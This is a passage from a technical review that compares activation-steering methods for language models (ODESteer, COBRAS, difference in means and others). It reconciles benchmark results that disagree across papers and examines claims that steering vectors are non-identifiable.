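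Householder pseudo-rotation (HPR), another baseline, uses a linear probe but rotates the activation instead of adding to it, which keeps its length fixed. HPR scored 57.0 on Llama, about a third of the way from the linear probe's score to that of the single nonlinear step, and the proportion was similar on Mistral. HPR also trains a network to choose the angle of rotation, so this comparison, too, involves more than one change.

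The ablation is also weak evidence about the accuracy of the ratio. Zhao and colleagues fitted both classifiers on 40% of 5,918 question-answer pairs, or about 2,400 examples. Because this is fewer than Llama's 4,096 coordinates and ODESteer's 8,000 features, both classifiers can almost certainly separate their training examples perfectly. The size of the fitted ratio then depends mostly on the regularisation.

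### The same baselines in a second paper

Dalili and colleagues built COBRAS on the ODESteer code and reran many of the same methods. These are the truthfulness scores from both papers.

| Model and source | Unsteered | ITI | CAA | Linear-AcT | MiMiC | ODESteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, Zhao and colleagues | 29.0 | 34.7 | 35.0 | 35.1 | 37.2 | 42.2 |
| Falcon, Dalili and colleagues | 29.1 | 32.8 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 32.9 | 32.1 |
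| Mistral, Zhao and colleagues | 39.3 | 46.4 | 45.9 | 46.0 | 45.5 | 59.9 |
| Mistral, Dalili and colleagues | 36.9 | 47.3 | 63.2 | 42.7 | 41.6 | 65.2 |
| Llama, Zhao and colleagues | 45.0 | 54.4 | 51.7 | 52.4 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| Llama, Dalili and colleagues | 43.0 | 53.6 | 61.0 | 51.0 | 52.8 | 62.5 |
| Qwen, Zhao and colleagues | 65.9 | 65.8 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 65.3 | 70.7 |
| Qwen, Dalili and colleagues | 64.8 | 65.0 | 67.7 | 67.0 | 62.5 | 69.2 |

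In the ODESteer paper, ODESteer leads CAA by 7.2 points on Falcon, 14.0 on Mistral, 11.5 on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen. In the COBRAS paper, ODESteer trails CAA by 5.8 points on Falcon and leads by 2.0 on Mistral, 1.5 on Llama and 1.5 on Qwen. This Llama lead is smaller than either method's standard deviation over three runs. The COBRAS paper therefore provides much weaker evidence that a flexible ratio estimate beats a difference in means.

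The rankings also differ between the two papers. For the six steering methods that both tested (the five in the table and RepE), the rank correlation is 0.26 on Falcon and between 0.66 and 0.83 on the other models. On Llama, CAA moves from fifth place to second.

### Why the scores differ

The judges don't explain the disagreement on truthfulness, because both papers used the same two public judge models and their unsteered scores differ by at most 2.4 points. The papers do combine the ratings differently. Zhao and colleagues' scores match the product of the average truthfulness and informativeness ratings, while Dalili and colleagues counted the answers that were both true and informative. But using the product for both papers would widen the disagreement for CAA on Mistral. Dalili and colleagues' averages of 74.7% true and 88.2% informative would give a score of 65.9, compared with Zhao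 and colleagues' 45.9.

The choice of layer doesn't explain CAA's higher score on Mistral either. Zhao and colleagues chose each model's layer by testing CAA, and on Mistral, CAA didn't score much above 47 at any layer from 11 to 18.

Steering strength is a more likely explanation. In the ODESteer paper, Zhao and colleagues searched over strengths for ITI and RepE, whose vectors have length 1, and otherwise generally kept the settings from the original papers. In the COBRAS paper, Dalili and colleagues also searched over strengths for CAA and reported the best result. The toxicity results on Falcon suggest that this made a large difference. CAA had a toxicity of 0.244 and a perplexity of 15.9 in the ODESteer paper, compared with 0.076 and 75.6 in the COBRAS paper, as we would expect from much stronger steering.

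But steering strength doesn't explain ODESteer's drop from 42.2 to 32.1 on Falcon, because Dalili and colleagues included the original range of strengths in their search. They also fitted on about half the question-answer pairs instead of 40%, but slightly more data shouldn't lower the score by ten points. On toxicity, the two papers report the same score for ODESteer on Falcon, 0.188, so the method was apparently working. The cause of the drop is unknown.

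Repeating the experiment with new seeds would not have exposed this problem. The standard deviations over three runs were 0.1 and 0.7 points, so the gap between the papers is about 25 times its standard error. That standard error measures only the random variation within one set-up, and the difference between set-ups is much larger.

The helpfulness results are even harder to compare. The unsteered Llama had an average reward of −15.1 in one paper and −10.3 in the other, so the papers must have differed in the reward model, the prompts or the generated answers.

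### Direction and strength in COBRAS

COBRAS came first in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task in its own paper. The exception was toxicity on Falcon, where CAA scored very low but produced damaged text. On truthfulness, COBRAS beat CAA by 7.1 points on Llama and by 2.0 to 3.2 points on the other three models.

This advantage probably doesn't come from a better local estimate of the ratio. Although COBRAS's kernel favours nearby examples, its bandwidth comes from the distance to the furthest one. The kernel therefore never falls below $e^{-1/2} = 0.61$, and the nearest example gets at most 1.65 times the kernel weight of the furthest.

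Dalili and colleagues tested the weights on Llama with the support gate on. Replacing all the weights, including those from the transport plan, with equal weights lowered the truthfulness score from 63.6 to 62.9, a change no larger than the variation between runs. When the weights are equal and the examples are at roughly similar angles from the activation, COBRAS's direction is close to the difference in means of the rescaled activations, minus the part that would change the activation's length.

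The rule for strength mattered far more. COBRAS steers less when an activation already points along the difference in means. When Dalili and colleagues removed this rule, the score fell to 34.3, and shortening the steps to match the original average length raised it only to 50.4. Most of the loss was in informativeness. But the benefit depends on the model. On Qwen, without gating and with a different step length, a constant coefficient scored 71.2 and the default rule scored 68.4.

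Xenos and colleagues' covariance projection outscored plain CAA on AxBench, but it also uses examples of other concepts, which CAA doesn't. Those extra examples, rather than the estimator, could explain some or all of the difference.

### Means, principal components and classifiers

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared simpler estimators while holding the layer, the position and the contrast pairs fixed. They begin with a theorem about the best constant shift. If $\Delta$ is the difference within a random pair and $\delta$ is its average, then for any vector $v$

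$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\Delta-v\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert\Delta-\delta\rVert^2+\lVert\delta-v\rVert^2.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $v$, so the error is smallest when $v = \delta$. No other constant vector brings negative activations closer, on average, to their positive partners. The theorem only covers distance between activations, so whether a shorter distance produces better behaviour has to be tested.

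Im and Li tested seven behaviours, including corrigibility, refusal and wealth-seeking, on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a validation set to choose each method's multiplier. The table shows the probability of the target answer, averaged over the seven behaviours.

| Vector | Steering towards the behaviour | Steering away from it |
|---|---|---|
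| Difference in means | 71.1% | 22.6% |
| Linear classifier | 56.2% | 33.1% |
| Principal component of the differences | 53.0% | 41.5% |
| Principal component of the activations | 53.0% | 44.8% |

The difference in means was best for every behaviour in both directions. In Im and Li's plot of the corrigibility activations, the classifier's vector pointed in a similar direction to the difference in means but was much shorter. They tried multipliers only up to 3, so a vector a third as long would need the largest multiplier just to match the length of the difference in means at a multiplier of 1. Some of the classifier's disadvantage may therefore come from its vector's length. The more basic problem with the principal components was that they were nearly perpendicular to the direction in which positive and negative activations mostly differed.

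The result is less clear for open-ended answers, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10 for the target behaviour. Im and Li measured the change in rating between multipliers of −1 and 1. The difference in means produced the largest change for four behaviours and the classifier for three, but the classifier produced the larger average change (1.65 against 1.09), mainly because it changed the corrigibility rating by 7.58.

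The ranking also depends on how often the unsteered model already behaves as intended. On multiple-choice questions where it already preferred the target answer, adding the difference in means lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by between 7 and 53 percentage points, while the classifier raised it for all seven. A constant shift fitted to move negative activations can overshoot when added to an activation that is already positive.

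### The same estimator with different data

*Genesis Steering* held the estimator fixed and varied the contrast set. It computed a difference-in-means vector for refusal from each of seven datasets, using 128 examples per side, and scaled every vector to length 1. For each test prompt, it checked whether any whole-number strength in a set range changed the model's response from compliance to refusal or the reverse. Steerability is the share of prompts whose response changed, averaged over the two kinds of change.

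Across the datasets, steerability ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 on Tülu-3-8B and from 0.67 to 0.96 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The datasets ranked similarly on the two models (rank correlation 0.89). Every vector was tried at a range of strengths, so differences in vector length can't explain these results. But choosing the best strength separately for each prompt inflates all the scores.

With the same estimator, steerability was thus about a quarter to a third lower with the worst contrast set than with the best. A comparison of estimators on one contrast set may not hold on another, particularly if some estimators are more sensitive than others to the flaws in the worse set.

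### Many vectors with similar effects

Even a fair comparison of behaviour can't always identify the best direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different steering vectors have the same effect. For a small shift $\lambda v$, the model's output logits are approximately

$$o(a+\lambda v) \approx o(a)+\lambda Jv,$$

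where the Jacobian $J$ is a matrix that describes how each logit responds to each coordinate of the activation. If $Jv_0 = 0$ for some vector $v_0$, then $v$ and $v+v_0$ produce the same logits. All such vectors $v_0$ form the null space of $J$. If it contains anything besides zero, outputs alone can't tell us which of infinitely many vectors we used.

The algebra is correct, but the size of the null space in real models is an open question. Llama's vocabulary is far larger than its 4,096 activation dimensions, so the shape of $J$ does not require a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space's size from the covariance of activations on 200 prompts and found only about 60 directions with substantial variance in Llama. But 200 activations from any model can vary in at most 199 directions. Covariance also measures how activations vary, while the argument concerns which directions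 affect the output. The authors acknowledge that they did not verify that the two match.

Their experiments covered five traits, such as formality and politeness, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each trait, they compared the difference in means from 50 pairs with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. To measure how much the vectors' effects differed, they used Cohen's $d$, the gap between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. The largest $d$ was 0.25, and $d$ was 0.19 for sentiment on Llama, where the cosine was −0.54.

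As with Braun's prompt formats, vectors this different can have equal effects on a single score, because for small shifts only the component along $g$, the direction that raises the score fastest, matters. Two unit vectors with a cosine of −0.54 can each have a cosine of up to 0.48 with $g$. This is possible even if $J$ has no null space, because nearly every direction that might affect the full set of logits has little effect on one score.

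### Testing the claim of equal effects

Two vectors also have equal effects if neither has any effect. To rule this out, we need to know how much each vector changed the trait compared with no steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot trait scores at several strengths but don't report an effect size for steering itself. Steering did change the next-token logits. The smallest change, for formality on Qwen, had a norm of 44, or roughly 0.1 logits per token over a vocabulary of about 150,000. A few tokens may have changed much more, but that wouldn't establish that the answers became more formal.

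The comparisons are also too imprecise to show that the effects are equal. With 100 prompts per condition, Cohen's $d$ has a standard error of about 0.14, so a measured value of 0.19 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.5. To support a claim of equal effects, the whole interval must lie within the negligible range.

In another test, they added a random unit vector perpendicular to the steering vector. The average absolute effect was about 0.12 on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen, close to the 0.11 that chance alone would produce. This is good evidence that the perturbations had little effect, but that may be because they were too small. The paper doesn't report the lengths of the steering vectors, and a perpendicular unit vector would turn a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees but one of length 10 by only 6 degrees.

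Even a large random perturbation to a steering vector should barely change its effect on one trait. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with $g$. If the steering vector has a cosine of 0.3 with $g$, adding a random perpendicular vector of the same length changes its effect on the trait by about 5%.

When measuring the effect on logits, Venkatesh and Kurapath did match the vectors' lengths. The perturbations changed the logits by 85% to 105% as much as steering did on Qwen, and by 54% to 84% as much on Llama, so these vectors lie well outside the null space.

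The authors emphasise a different comparison, in which adding the perturbation changes the logits less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. Simple geometry predicts this result. Let steering change the logits by $B$ and the perturbation by $P$, in roughly perpendicular directions. Replacing the steering vector removes one change and adds another, for a total of about $\sqrt{B^2+P^2}$. The ratio they report should therefore be about

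$$\frac{P}{\sqrt{B^2+P^2}},$$

which is always below 1 and equals 0.71 when $P = B$. The measured ratios on Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73. For formality on Llama, the formula gives 0.48 and the measured ratio was 0.47.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's test on new topics and genres produced some larger differences. For truthfulness and agreeableness, Cohen's $d$ between the original and perturbed vectors reached about 0.7 on the familiar prompts. They attribute this to higher variance in the classifier's scores, but Cohen's $d$ is the gap between averages divided by the standard deviation, so more variance would make it smaller for the same gap.

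The experiments are therefore weak evidence for a large null space. Even without one, good steering doesn't establish that a vector is the model's own direction for a trait, because one score can't distinguish between most directions.

### Steering scores and the accuracy of the ratio

The same limitation applies to density ratios. Because ODESteer normalises its gradient, an estimated log ratio three times too large everywhere would give the same steered answers and benchmark scores as the correct one. An accurate ratio can also produce low scores if the user chooses the wrong steering strength, just as CAA's score on Mistral differed by 17 points between two papers that computed its direction in the same way.

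To find out whether ODESteer's ratio is accurate, we would have to test the ratio itself on new activations. For instance, if the two sets are equally large, about 90% of the examples that the classifier gives a 90% chance of being positive should be positive. We could then measure how accurate several estimators' gradients are on data built to have a known ratio, and check whether the more accurate estimators also steer better at the same shift length.
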